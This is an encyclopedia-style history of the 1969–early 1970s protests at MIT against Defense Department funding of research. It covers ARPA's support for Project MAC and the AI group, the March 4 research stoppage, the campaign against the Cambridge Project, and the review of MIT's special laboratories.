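# Anti-war protests against military-funded computing and AI research at MIT, 1969 to the early 1970s

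## How the Defense Department came to pay for computing and AI at MIT

Between 1969 and the early 1970s, students and some faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) protested against the research that the US Defense Department paid for there. They mainly targeted two large laboratories that worked on missile guidance, radar and other military equipment, but they also opposed computing research. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for most of MIT's computing research, including the work of one of the world's first artificial intelligence (AI) groups. Protesters eventually marched on the building where that group had its offices.

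### ARPA and its computing office

The Eisenhower administration set up ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. ARPA's job was to prevent more such surprises, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. ARPA was briefly the Pentagon's space agency, but NASA took over that work and ARPA turned to missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests, rocket propellants and new materials. It built no laboratories of its own. A small staff, many of them scientists on loan from universities and industry, found people worth funding and often committed money several years ahead. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, cared more about a project's scientific merit than its immediate military use.

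In 1962 Ruina opened ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, partly for military reasons. President Kennedy had asked the year before for better command-and-control systems, the communications and computers that commanders use to follow events and send orders. *Project MAC* (Van Vleck, 2025), a history by a former staff member, quotes MIT's Fernando Corbató, one of the inventors of time-sharing, repeating a story that the Cuban missile crisis had shocked the Pentagon into the decision. The crisis came in October 1962, well after Kennedy's request, so it can't be the whole explanation.

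Ruina hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had come to computers through air defence, to run the office. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he recalled joining an MIT air-defence study in the early 1950s that "needed one psychologist and 20 physicists". The study led to Lincoln Laboratory, where Licklider helped start a group that worked on how to present radar and computer information to the people using it. He then moved to a Cambridge research firm, learned to program, and became convinced that people should work with computers in something like a conversation. Van Vleck writes that Licklider took the ARPA job on condition that he could pursue that idea.

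### Project MAC and the AI group

Most people who used a computer in those years handed a stack of punched cards to an operator, who ran them together with everyone else's and returned the results hours later. If the program had a mistake, they started again. Time-sharing avoided this wait by switching one computer rapidly among many terminals, so that each user seemed to have the machine to themselves. Corbató's team at MIT demonstrated a version with four users in November 1961.

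A year later Licklider and Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, shared a train back from a meeting on command and control that a contractor had organised for the Air Force. Licklider suggested that ARPA pay for a single large project to bring together MIT's computer researchers, including those working on AI. Fano wrote the proposal between Thanksgiving and New Year. ARPA authorised an initial $2.22 million on March 1, 1963, and paid it through the Office of Naval Research. Project MAC started work that July. Its name stood for Multiple-Access Computer or Machine-Aided Cognition, depending on which part of the project one belonged to. Van Vleck cites an estimate from MIT's records that ARPA spent about $25 million on it between 1963 and 1970.

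The money went three ways, in roughly equal parts. One part paid for building time-sharing systems, first an improved version of Corbató's and then the much more ambitious Multics, which took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as planned. Another part paid for researchers in other subjects across MIT to use the computers. The rest went to the AI group.

That group was older than Project MAC. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two young mathematicians, had started it in the late 1950s through a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who then directed MIT's electronics research laboratory. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. The military also funded the laboratory, so the AI group had indirect Pentagon support before ARPA's computing office existed. McCarthy left for Stanford in the early 1960s, and Seymour Papert joined Minsky in running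 the group.

AI researchers badly needed time-sharing. In *A Marriage of Convenience*, a student history of the laboratory by Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001), the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer says the old way of running programs "was death on AI programming", because programmers needed a dozen exchanges with the machine in an hour and got about one a day. Even so, the AI group never became a close part of Project MAC. It had its own computers, wrote its own time-sharing system, and left in 1970 to become a separate laboratory. Fano remembered that the group even had its own contract with ARPA, and he suspected that somebody did not trust him to give it enough.

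ARPA set few conditions on its funding. The AI group received about a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million annual budget, or some $770,000 a year, "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council. For the first ten or fifteen years, Minsky, McCarthy and their colleagues elsewhere could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. *Project MAC*, a page of the official history of the agency, now called DARPA, still places the whole programme within "broad-based command and control research". ARPA was paying for abilities that it expected the armed forces to want eventually, and it let the researchers choose the problems.

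MIT's AI work is hard to judge from a list of its topics. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) is mostly about computer vision, which sounds harmless. But the Stanford Research Institute, which ARPA also funded, worked on vision too, and its AI researchers openly aimed to build machines capable of "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment".

### 545 Technology Square

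Project MAC and the AI group worked at 545 Technology Square, part of a new office complex just off campus that MIT had invested in. The first computer room took up the west half of the ninth floor. Administrators, professors and graduate students had offices on the eighth, and the time-sharing group later moved to the fifth. In its annual report for 1969–70, Project MAC (1970) counted about 270 people, including some 60 staff and students who worked on AI with Minsky, Papert and a few other professors. By then NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Library of Medicine were contributing money alongside ARPA.

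Licklider had left ARPA and returned to MIT, where he became Fano's associate director in February 1968 and was director by the time the protests began. He was an obvious example for anyone who suspected that the Pentagon and the university had grown too close, since he had first offered MIT the money as an ARPA official and now ran the project that spent it.

None of this work was secret, and anyone could obtain the annual reports. Project MAC's report for 1967–68 covers chess programs, the structure of atonal music, the automatic reading of cervical smears and the printing of library cards. It also lists resident guests from Yale, Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital, as well as from Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop and the Sandia Corporation, which engineered nuclear weapons.

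The social science section of that report lists the ComCom project, directed by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. In November 1969 *The Old Mole*, a radical newspaper in Cambridge, called ComCom research in psychological warfare. Knight (2018) reprints the article in *Why Smash MIT?*. The description is the protesters' own, but at least one project they singled out by name had been using Project MAC's support, so their interest in the computers was not only about who paid for them.

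### The special laboratories and the size of the defence money

Project MAC was a small part of what the Pentagon paid for at MIT. Most of the money went to the two "special laboratories", which MIT owned but barely supervised.

MIT created Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 at the request of the Air Force, which wanted it to design a defence against Soviet bombers. The result was SAGE, a network of 23 centres in which computers gathered radar reports and showed operators where aircraft were. It cost somewhere between $8 billion and $12 billion, and it was out of date when the last centre opened in 1963, because by then the Soviet threat came from missiles. But SAGE and the MIT computer behind it contributed greatly to computing, including early work on graphics, digital communication and time-sharing. In 1958 Lincoln also lent the campus an experimental computer, the TX-0, on a long-term basis,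 and several students who learned on it later worked for Minsky. By the late 1960s the laboratory had developed a radar that could detect people moving under jungle foliage, for use in Vietnam.

The Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, specialised in guidance. It worked on the Apollo moon flights and designed the system that would steer the several nuclear warheads on each of the Navy's new Poseidon missiles. Draper defended this work. He told The Harvard Crimson (1969) that he had no objection to a new laboratory for urban problems, but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" He also doubted that there was enough civilian money to keep his investigators at MIT.

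In the autumn of 1969, *Universities*, Time's report on the dispute, said the Pentagon had paid MIT $108 million the previous year, more than any other American university received. Only $17 million of that went to research on the campus. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Instrumentation Laboratory received about $27 million, half of its yearly budget. If both publications were counting the same year, that leaves more than $60 million for Lincoln Laboratory.

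Van Vleck gives Project MAC's budget for 1969–70 as $4.3 million but warns that his figures may be inaccurate. Even if the Pentagon had provided all of it, the budget would have been about 4 per cent of MIT's defence money, and the AI group's share a little over 1 per cent. The protesters' figures were close to the magazine's. *The Old Mole* cited "over $100 million a year" and called MIT the tenth largest Defense Department research contractor in the country.

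Secrecy divided MIT's military-funded research more sharply than money did. Most of the military research at the special laboratories was classified, while the campus research was open. Time reported that people generally thought of the campus funding as "clean" money, and gave computer technology as the example. Moderate critics at MIT objected to the special laboratories because secret research violated the principle of free inquiry and because the laboratories drew talent away from problems like housing and pollution. Radical students objected to research aimed at killing people. The objection to secrecy did not apply to Project MAC, and the objection to killing applied only indirectly. Opponents of computing research at MIT therefore had to base their case on the source of the money or on what the Pentagon might one day do with the results.

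### From Berlin to the missile debate

Students in West Berlin had already made the argument about money. MIT and the Technische Universität Berlin held a joint conference there on the computer in the university from July 22 to August 2, 1968. A Hungarian notice from that year, *Computer a műszaki egyetemeken*, gives the dates and reports 1,200 participants. The main attraction was time-sharing. People typed questions at terminals in Berlin, and Project MAC's IBM computer in Cambridge sent back answers by transatlantic cable.

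MIT Technology Review's *Operation Berlin* (2017) recounts that left-wing students at the Berlin university had been rioting, and that Gordon Brown, the dean who had dismissed Project MAC as folly, considered calling off the conference. The conference went ahead. The students threw nothing, but they published an angry article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. They complained that if their university got a time-shared computer, the professors would keep it for themselves, and that MIT could afford its computer research only because it took government money to develop technologies of war.

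The second complaint was partly right about MIT's finances. The Defense Department had paid for the computer that answered Berlin's questions, and MIT did develop technologies of war, but mainly in other laboratories and under other contracts. Neither complaint was about AI. The first was about who would get to use the machine, which had little to do with the military.

The war in Vietnam helped turn this kind of funding into a public issue by the end of 1968. More than half a million American troops were there. Research for the Pentagon had looked like a patriotic duty in the Second World War, but many students now saw it as taking part in the Vietnam War, and the foliage radar made that connection hard to deny.

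The other was the anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, a system of radars and interceptor rockets meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. The Johnson administration had decided to build a limited version, at an estimated $8 billion, and the generals were expected to press for a full one at $40 billion. Scientists and engineers could object to the ABM as experts, arguing that it would not work or would speed up the arms race, without having to call themselves radicals. Many of them were at MIT, where Lincoln Laboratory was doing ABM research, according to *The Old Mole*. Time's *Education* pages later named MIT's provost, Jerome Wiesner, as a critic of Vietnam policy and a major organiser of the campaign against the ABM in 1969. Wiesner had given McCarthy and Minsky their first room.

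## The research stoppage of March 4, 1969

MIT's first large protest against the Vietnam War took place in November 1967, when several hundred students sat in against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the armed forces. A year later a group of student organisations offered sanctuary to Mike O'Connor, a soldier who had left the Army without permission. Hundreds of young people camped with him in a hall of the student centre, and several thousand others, most of them from MIT, came to argue or watch. The authorities seized him in the early hours of November 10. Murray Eden, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, tells the story in his introduction to *March 4* (Allen, 1970), which collects the talks that students and faculty organised over the next few months.

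### From "strike" to "stoppage"

That month, some physics graduate students having dinner at Joel Feigenbaum's house wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended. Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl took up the idea. Chodos recalled in Inside Higher Ed (2019) that only Rubenzahl was an MIT student. The other two had come from Cornell with their adviser, Kurt Gottfried, who was on sabbatical at MIT.

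The plan soon shrank to a single day. Eden doubted that even a longer strike would have had much effect, since a halt to basic research might embarrass the government but would not interrupt the industries supplying the war. On November 20 the students showed a draft statement to Gottfried, who rewrote it and took it to other physicists. The organisers may have picked March 4 both because two important speakers were free, as Eden says, and because the date sounds like an order to march forth, as Chodos says.

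The students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC) in December and at first planned the day with the faculty. The professors did not want to harm MIT, even symbolically, and many students thought them well-meaning but timid. In January SACC wrote an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, who had said that universities should assist the Defense Department. SACC asked him to promote university ties with the departments responsible for health, housing and transportation instead. The professors on the planning committee refused to commit the other signers of the March 4 statement to the letter, so SACC collected its own signatures.

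Then the magazine Science ran the headline "Scientists Plan Research Strike at M.I.T. on March 4". Chodos had promised its reporter a scoop and told him to hurry when a local newspaper seemed about to publish first. The word "strike" alarmed many faculty members. One prominent professor wrote to MIT's president, Howard Johnson, about the danger of a political split, and urged the physicist Hans Bethe not to speak. Three others wrote to Science to explain that nobody was planning a strike.

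Eden also thought "strike" was the wrong word because most scientists regarded research as a way of life and jealously guarded their time for it, so giving up a day of it was a voluntary personal sacrifice rather than a weapon against an employer. After more trouble over a story in The Boston Globe, the organisers agreed to separate. SACC would run the students' sessions, and a new group, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), would run the faculty's. Eden writes that the two groups got on much better afterwards.

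### What each group wanted

The faculty statement, which UCS now publishes as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), made five proposals. The signers wanted to:

- keep government policy on science and technology under continuing examination;
- turn applied research away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems;
- ask students to think about these issues before helping to build destructive weapons;
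- oppose the ABM, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons;
- find out whether scientists and engineers could organise for political action.

Stopping research for a day was to be the first step. The signers did not ask anyone to give up Pentagon money.

The Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC) wanted to build a political counterweight to the military and its contractors. Its *March Fourth Student Statement* listed six "predicaments": the military's influence on national policy, the universities' dependence on military money, the shortage of other research jobs, the draft, the neglect of problems at home, and the exclusion of poor and black students from colleges like MIT, where only 22 of 7,700 students were black.

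The complaint about jobs had some support. *Physics Today* reported that 1,285 physicists had used the job placement service at a New York meeting that winter, about 30 per cent more than the year before, while the number of employers had fallen from 192 to 167. SACC claimed that the Defense Department consumed more than 70 per cent of the federal budget, but its own *Information Sheet* put the department's share at 51.6 per cent, or 63.7 per cent for everything directly related to the military.

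In *An Open Letter to Undergraduates* (1969), SACC's student organisers also argued that people already working on weapons found it very hard to leave, whereas students could still choose their career and employer. They proposed a "teach-out" in the week before March 4, in which students would ask their professors to discuss the social and political implications of their courses and research.

### The case against stopping work

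In February the physicist Jerrold Zacharias and 17 colleagues published a reply, *Public Statement* (Abkowitz, Bloomfield et al., 1969). They supported the discussions and did not propose a boycott, but they objected to the stoppage on three grounds.

Critics of the stoppage argued that it looked like a protest, and that a protest implied its organisers had already made up their minds about the questions they wanted to discuss. Leon Trilling, an aeronautics professor who had signed the Union of Concerned Scientists statement, told the audience on March 4 that the signers were following their consciences and were not confronting anyone. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the statement had declared "determined opposition" to the anti-ballistic missile system before any panel met. The organisers answered it better by inviting speakers who openly disagreed with them.

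Zacharias's group also feared that the public would conclude that MIT's research was antisocial. The group described the research as overwhelmingly either pure science or work in areas such as pollution control and medical technology. That was a fair description of research on campus, but it left out the special laboratories, which accounted for just over half of MIT's spending. SACC told researchers that it wanted them to stop "not because your work is, in itself, objectionable" but to protest the context in which they did it.

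Their last objection was that nobody can turn research "on or off like a faucet", because it goes on for years and decades. Eden answered that a scientist is also a citizen, and that the private satisfactions of research can't always come first. The long timescale also suggests that a day's pause would do very little damage.

MIT's administration wanted the discussion without the stoppage. Wiesner, the provost, wrote to the organisers in December that a single day with little follow-up would achieve less than sustained work on arms control and domestic problems. MIT President Johnson and other administrators seemed to accept assurances that the protest was not against MIT. But the Faculty Council, made up of senior administrators, deans, department heads and laboratory directors, worried about how the public would see the protest. Herman Feshbach, the physicist who chaired the signers, began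 getting calls urging him to drop the stoppage.

In early February some sympathetic professors proposed a compromise. If the organisers gave up the stoppage, Johnson might call an official convocation, which would in effect give everyone the day off. But the programme would probably have been more neutral, and the UCS negotiators realised that they had not consulted the students. The talks failed. On February 18 Walter Rosenblith, who chaired the faculty, wired The New York Times that the event did not reflect a consensus of MIT's professors.

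A 2019 review in Science, excerpted in Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, says instead that UCS persuaded the administration to endorse a campus-wide day of reflection. Eden and Rosenblith's version is more likely to be right, because Eden took part in the planning and Rosenblith wrote at the time.

### March 4 at MIT and elsewhere

The talks began on the evening of March 3. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that scientists the government asked to build the ABM could refuse and organise others to refuse with them. William McMillan, a chemist who also worked for the RAND Corporation and had been science adviser to the American command in Vietnam, disagreed. He thought scientists had abandoned people they could have protected. He said that mines and booby traps caused more than 30 per cent of allied casualties and killed many civilians, and that better ways of detecting them would save lives.

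The next morning Ronald Probstein, a mechanical engineer, described how his MIT laboratory had moved away from missile research. Three years earlier the Defense Department had paid for all its work. The laboratory had since doubled its budget to about $600,000, and 65 per cent of that now went to subjects like air pollution, desalination and medicine. Money was still hard to find, and government agencies and oil companies had repeatedly turned down a proposal to study how to contain oil slicks. Someone in the audience asked how many Vietnamese children had died because of the remaining 35 per cent.

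Another panel discussed universities and the government. Eric Mann, a radical from SDS, reported that organisers at Lincoln Laboratory had found staff too frightened to attend or even to circulate a leaflet. The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling warned against turning every disagreement into a moral crusade, because people on a crusade can't compromise. The programme also included Representative George Brown of California and the Harvard biologist George Wald, and Bethe spoke about the ABM in the evening.

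Miller (1969), in *Demonstrations hit role of research*, a College Press Service report, cites an unattributed estimate that about half of MIT's 7,400 students took part. *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (1969), in Physics Today, reports that several thousand students and faculty came for all or part of the day. Both figures are compatible with the auditorium's capacity of about 1,200 if people came and went. But MIT's public relations office announced that research seemed to be continuing at close to its normal level. MIT had an interest in saying so, but a full auditorium doesn't show that work in the laboratories stopped.

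According to Miller, the most significant proposal from the MIT workshops was to end academic credit for theses based on classified work. *March 4*, a Harvard Crimson editorial published that day, pointed out that the proposals failed to excite many scientists at Harvard partly because the university had already banned classified research on campus.

Groups at 40 or more colleges and universities held their own events, according to Physics Today, while SACC put the number at about 50. Some called a strike, and others held only lectures or letter-writing sessions. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, the physicist Jack Uretsky and a new Federation of Responsible Scientists organised a 16-hour "work-in", in which 80 of the laboratory's 1,200 scientists worked double shifts to make up for the research lost elsewhere.

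### Computing and the AI group

Allen's volume lists Minsky among the 48 faculty sponsors, along with Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. Minsky was calling for less emphasis on military technology while ARPA paid for his laboratory. This was not strictly contradictory, because the UCS statement was about what scientists built, not who paid them.

Papert, Licklider and Fano are not among the 48 sponsors, or among the 18 professors who signed the public objection. This is weak evidence of their opinions, because UCS sent out its statement with only the original signers' names and no card for adding others, and several people called to complain. Neither Eden nor the reporters for Physics Today and the College Press Service mention whether Minsky or anyone else at Tech Square stopped work on March 4.

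Computing did come up. Mario Grignetti of Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the Cambridge firm where Licklider had learned to program, asked why people who studied computers for teaching or information retrieval should have to go to the military for money. He said researchers often had to invent a remote military use for civilian work, and he wanted Congress to move funding for such projects from the Pentagon to a new civilian agency. SACC had a similar plan for pure science. The Crimson supported that plan because military sponsors might put pressure on researchers and because it doubted that military agencies were the best judges of where science should go in the long run.

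One member of the audience asked where civilian money on the Pentagon's scale would come from. Another said that scientists felt intimidated by Defense Department funding, and gave the example of a Berkeley mathematician who had criticised the war while in Moscow and then had a grant application held up. But it was the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, that held up the application, so civilian funding could be political too. Probstein doubted that it would change much for scientists to do the same work and "just get the money from clean hands". His objection applies to any campaign against military funding of AI. A civilian sponsor might give researchers more freedom to choose their problems, but it would not stop the armed forces from using published results.

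David Dayton, an engineer from the Boston Industrial Mission, which tried to bring human values into industrial decisions, was enthusiastic about time-sharing. He imagined people reaching a shared computer from home, with a television as the screen, and thought the poor would benefit most. He believed Fano would speak about Project MAC later that day, but The Harvard Crimson's *Schedule of Events at M.I.T.* does not list Fano. It does list a panel for Saturday, March 8, on computers and data storage in the social sciences, with the MIT neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin. Allen's volume covers only March 3 and 4, so it does not record the panel's discussion.

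### What the day produced

On March 4, UCS announced that it would continue. In "Beyond March 4", a statement handed out that day, Gottfried (1969, *Founding Document*) argued that secrecy and technical complexity had put some of the most serious government decisions beyond public scrutiny. He thought scientists could help by explaining the consequences of new technology, and he assumed that the existing political system could still deal with those consequences. UCS would concentrate on threats to survival, including the arms race and changes to the climate caused by pollution. This was close to the continuing effort that Wiesner had asked for in December.

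SACC held about six meetings in the weeks after March 4, with an average attendance of about sixty. On March 17 those present voted unanimously for immediate withdrawal from Vietnam. Nixon had announced on March 14 that the ABM would protect missile sites instead of cities. In *SACC Newsletter* (1969), Feigenbaum wrote that SACC liked to think the stoppage had helped tone down the case for a larger system. The stoppage may have helped, but residents near the proposed missile site in Reading, Massachusetts, had also been protesting, and Feigenbaum expected the government to build the ABM anyway.

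SACC set up committees to turn its March 4 proposals into a campaign and to investigate MIT's military connections more thoroughly, especially in the humanities and social science departments. It broke up within months as students graduated and moved away, while UCS became a permanent organisation. Chodos had expected the opposite, with UCS fading away as the professors went back to their laboratories.

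## The campaign against the Cambridge Project and MIT's response

In March 1969, the month of the research stoppage, MIT asked ARPA for $7.69 million over five years for the Cambridge Project, which would build a computing system for social scientists. In its proposal, MIT argued that the work would help the Defense Department and listed data on peasants, protest movements and the Viet Cong. Radicals at MIT and Harvard spent much of the year trying to stop the project, alongside their larger campaign against the special laboratories.

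### A computer for the social sciences

Licklider and Ithiel de Sola Pool, the political scientist who ran ComCom, led the Cambridge Project. Klensin (2018) recalls working closely with both men in *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, a message to a mailing list on internet history. Klensin was in charge of the project's software but never learned which of them first thought of the project.

According to Bruck's Harvard Crimson article *Brass Tacks The Cambridge Project*, ARPA and MIT each had a practical problem. ARPA's behavioural science office needed something that would impress sceptical superiors without causing another scandal abroad like Project Camelot, a study the Army had started in 1964 of what causes revolutions and how governments might prevent them. Left-wing and university groups in Chile attacked Camelot as espionage, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1965. MIT's problem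 was an ageing IBM 7094 computer. Project MAC had developed time-sharing on it so that 30 people could use it at once, and had then moved on to a newer machine.

Time-sharing suited social scientists because they could ask one question of their survey data, see the answer, and use it to choose the next question. Each statistical program of the time required data in its own format, so researchers tended to design studies around whatever program they had. Klensin says the project was meant to reverse this by letting many programs work on the same data.

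The proposal's title described a programme in "Computer Analysis and Modeling in the Behavioral Sciences", and opponents called it Project CAM. The name matches the initials of "Computer Analysis and Modeling", though Klensin remembers it only from a conspiracy theory about "MAC" spelled backwards.

### The pamphlet's case

While ARPA was still considering the request, opponents published *Project CAM Exposed*, a pamphlet that quotes the proposal at length with page numbers. The proposal described Project MAC as partly the foundation and partly the model for the new project. It listed 24 collections of data as useful, including UN voting records, Chinese provincial statistics, files on "all the tribes and peoples of the world", and material on youth movements, mass unrest and peasant attitudes. One of its examples of research was a study of when peasants' protests become violent. Another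 used several thousand interviews with Viet Cong that the RAND Corporation was about to release.

The pamphlet's main argument was that computers would let officials use social science much faster. It claimed that officials threw away most of the social science they paid for, but ARPA was planning a network to link computers at universities and military contractors. In the pamphlet's example, an official facing a student rebellion in Chile could learn that a Berkeley researcher had once surveyed Chilean students, telephone for access, and have an analysis after about four hours at a terminal in the Pentagon. The pamphlet argued that a government trying to dominate other countries would use this to put down popular movements more efficiently. It added that basic research would not be harmless either, because a theory of why peasants become revolutionaries would help anyone trying to stop them.

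The writers also feared what the money would do to MIT. They thought its social science already leaned heavily towards surveys, statistics and the training of government officials, and that several million dollars more would make this worse.

Critics of the Cambridge Project expected its defenders to reply that the research would be open to everyone, and called this openness "a smokescreen for objective partiality". They argued that a radical who wanted to use the system would have to pay for a survey, accept a public association with ARPA, and believe that surveys were worth doing. Few would meet all three conditions, so most users would be people who already worked with the government.

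### Tools, data and who could use them

Licklider told SACC members that the proposal was only about developing interactive computing. The project's backers later added that it would do no classified work, make its methods and data available to competent researchers everywhere, and give the sponsor no special access.

The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the proposal. The proposal said that the government and the Defense Department had behavioural problems and "need pertinent behavioral science information in solving those problems". It called the work basic research but said it would probably lead to many applications, some of them civilian, such as better teaching, fewer industrial disputes and a lower risk of war. But Bruck, who read the final draft, found that most of its 82 pages stressed the value of the research to the Pentagon.

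The budget gives Licklider more support. Of the $1.51 million for the first year, $670,000 was for computers and communications, and even according to the pamphlet, most of the money would pay for computing and for the staff who developed the programs. The named studies were also examples. By 1971 almost none had become part of the project, according to Lennihan in another Crimson article, *The Cambridge Project*. Some had ended, some had sponsors who objected to Pentagon money, and some were never meant to join. Klensin is confident that nobody built or tried to build a central data archive, since that would have been his job. He doesn't remember the list of data, but his memory is probably wrong here, because the pamphlet, Bruck and Lennihan all quote it.

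The pamphlet was right about how MIT had promoted the project but mostly wrong about what the researchers would do. That doesn't settle whether the work was harmless. Lennihan thought the methods would be more useful to the military than any single study of peasants. A program that could recognise themes in documents, for example, might help the CIA sort through more raw intelligence than its staff could read. But the main Pentagon use that Klensin recalls came after the project ended, when a company supplied the project's software to a Defense Department office that used it mainly to analyse the department's budget.

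The critics had a stronger case on openness. Hayward Alker, an MIT political scientist who had helped draft the proposal, told Bruck that only organisations with experience of computerised social science could apply the results. The Defense Department sponsored well over half of the government-funded research in that field. Licklider had reportedly offered the facilities to dissident graduate students for work they chose themselves, perhaps for the Black Panther Party. Alker asked how much money the Panthers had for computing. Pool compared the project's methods to averaging, which a student protester can use as easily as an official. But anyone can calculate an average with a pencil, and very few people in 1969 could afford a time-shared computer. The objection would weaken only as computers became cheap and easy to use, and the project did some work on making them easier for beginners.

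Pool also believed that social science would make powerful people more humane, and the Harvard political scientist Karl Deutsch thought that ignorant governments were more dangerous than well-informed ones. Bruck replied that American foreign policy served the interests of those who made it, and that better information could make an oppressive policy more effective. Pool's research might have helped to prevent the war if the war was a mistake, or to win it if it was deliberate.

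### The protests of September and October

In June, ARPA approved $1.51 million for the project's first year. ARPA badly wanted Harvard to join MIT as an official sponsor, but Harvard had not yet decided, so the autumn protests began there.

On September 26 about 300 people attended a rally at Harvard, and 175 of them marched into the office of Dean Franklin Ford. *175 March Into Univ. Hall, Protest Project Cambridge* (Hollander and Magalif, 1969) describes an orderly visit. Ford had asked for the doors to be left open. A member of the November Action Committee, part of the alliance later known as NAC, read out a demand for the project's "total dismemberment". Ford said that he had no strong moral feeling about the project yet, but that he had reservations about any philosophy that treated collecting knowledge as evil in itself. *Afro Opposes Cambridge Project, Wants No Harvard Participation*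 (Uhlaner, 1969) reports that in October the black students' organisation Harvard Afro also came out against Harvard's participation, although it thought there was little chance of making the government stop the project.

On October 3, SACC and the Rosa Luxemburg chapter of SDS marched on a closed meeting of the Corporation, MIT's governing board. Wiesner, other administrators and the campus patrol met them behind a barricade of tables. Kashi and Carhart (1969), in *SACC, RLSDS confront Corporation*, from the student newspaper The Tech, report that the pushing lasted about two minutes and that the Corporation then let in some 20 students. SDS demanded an end to all war-related research and to Project CAM, with no layoffs or pay cuts. George Katsiaficas, who chaired the fraternities' council, asked which Corporation members opposed the war. Most raised their hands, but nobody answered when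 he asked why they were perpetuating it.

A week later, on October 10, about 200 students visited MIT's Center for International Studies, where Pool worked. Magalif reported in *November Action Radicals 'Visit' Without Violence, M. I. T. Research Center* that they kept the secretaries from working but stayed to argue with the staff. Pool drew the largest crowd, about 50 people. He wore a badge opposing MIRV, the system of multiple nuclear warheads that MIT was helping to develop. The centre's director called the visit "by and large a useful exercise", though a little too disruptive.

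Licklider, like Pool, was not an obvious hawk. He and Fano signed a faculty call that autumn for prompt and total withdrawal from Vietnam. *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley* (Gade, 2018) retells a story from a biography of Licklider in which protesters were trying to burn copies of his proposal. Licklider showed them that the pages would burn better if fanned out, and set fire to his own copy. Klensin remembers project staff who worked for him during the day and picketed the project at night.

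### The review of the special laboratories

MIT's administration was more concerned about the special laboratories. In the spring of 1969, President Howard Johnson appointed a 22-member review panel, known as the Pounds Panel after its chairman. He asked it to consider what the laboratories meant for MIT's "prime responsibility for education and research" and for its service to the nation, according to an archival description at the American Institute of Physics.

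The panel recommended keeping the laboratories but moving them towards domestic and social problems. It agreed that Poseidon had gone beyond basic research and no longer belonged at a university. It split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. Time reported that most members thought these might carry passengers between cities, but that Noam Chomsky, a panel member, expected governments to use them against rebellions.

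On October 22 more than 95 per cent of the professors voting chose to keep both laboratories provisionally. Johnson told them that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). He also warned that MIT might have to give up the laboratories if it could not find enough civilian money. One of the two main Poseidon contracts still had until December 1973 to run, and an official told The Tech that work might continue after that to complete MIT's commitment.

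A study by one of MIT's lawyers concluded that the institute had no right to end research contracts on its own and might have to pay the government's cost of finishing the work elsewhere. Elkin, Kaiser, Dennis and colleagues (1969) write in *Rally, sit-in protest war research* that MIT would owe no penalty if the Navy ended the Poseidon contracts itself. Critics thought the cost was small compared with the benefit of stopping the work.

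MIT eventually decided to separate the Instrumentation Laboratory from the university and renamed the laboratory after Draper. In MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), Johnson wrote that the laboratory's "disengagement" had continued through 1970–71, slowed by a general decline in its field and the need to keep the laboratory financially sound.

Chomsky had argued against separation. He wanted military research to stay on campus, where students and professors could see it and organise against it, because a separate laboratory would do the same work with less scrutiny. Separation addressed the moderates' complaint that secret weapons work was wrong for a university, but not the objections of critics who thought nobody should do the work at all.

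### The November Actions

NAC had grown into a coalition of about 25 radical groups from around Boston, and it didn't accept the faculty's compromise. It planned several days of disruption to make the war more costly for both MIT and Washington, a spokesman told Magalif, in *NAC Members to Occupy M. I. T. Offices Tomorrow*. It demanded an end to seven projects:

- the Cambridge Project, ComCom and the International Communism Project, all of which NAC placed at the Center for International Studies;
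- research on MIRV and on a system for stabilising helicopters, at the Instrumentation Laboratory;
- research on the ABM and on a radar for detecting moving targets, at Lincoln Laboratory.

Neither Project MAC nor the AI group was on NAC's list of seven projects, although the Cambridge Project depended on Project MAC's time-sharing. NAC may have left them out because each project on the list had an obvious military or political subject, while Project MAC mostly produced general-purpose tools. SACC supported the demands but rejected the use of violence to win them.

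On November 3 Johnson obtained a temporary court order against NAC and 14 named people, 11 of them current or former MIT students. It prohibited violence, damage, taking documents, disrupting MIT's normal work inside its buildings, and encouraging others to do these things. The faculty endorsed his decision 344 to 43, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Wins Court Order Against NAC Disruptions; Occupation Isn't Cancelled* (1969). NAC's lawyer argued that the order branded all demonstrators as troublemakers and discouraged lawful assembly, but a state judge refused to hear the challenge and a federal judge dismissed it.

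More than 1,000 people marched in the rain on November 4. The Center for International Studies had closed for the day, which NAC called a victory. The marchers then voted not to occupy the administration building, which annoyed NAC's leaders, who thought they had already settled the question. Sternhell reports in *1000 Protestors at M.I.T. Ask End to War Research* that most of the votes against occupying it came from SACC members.

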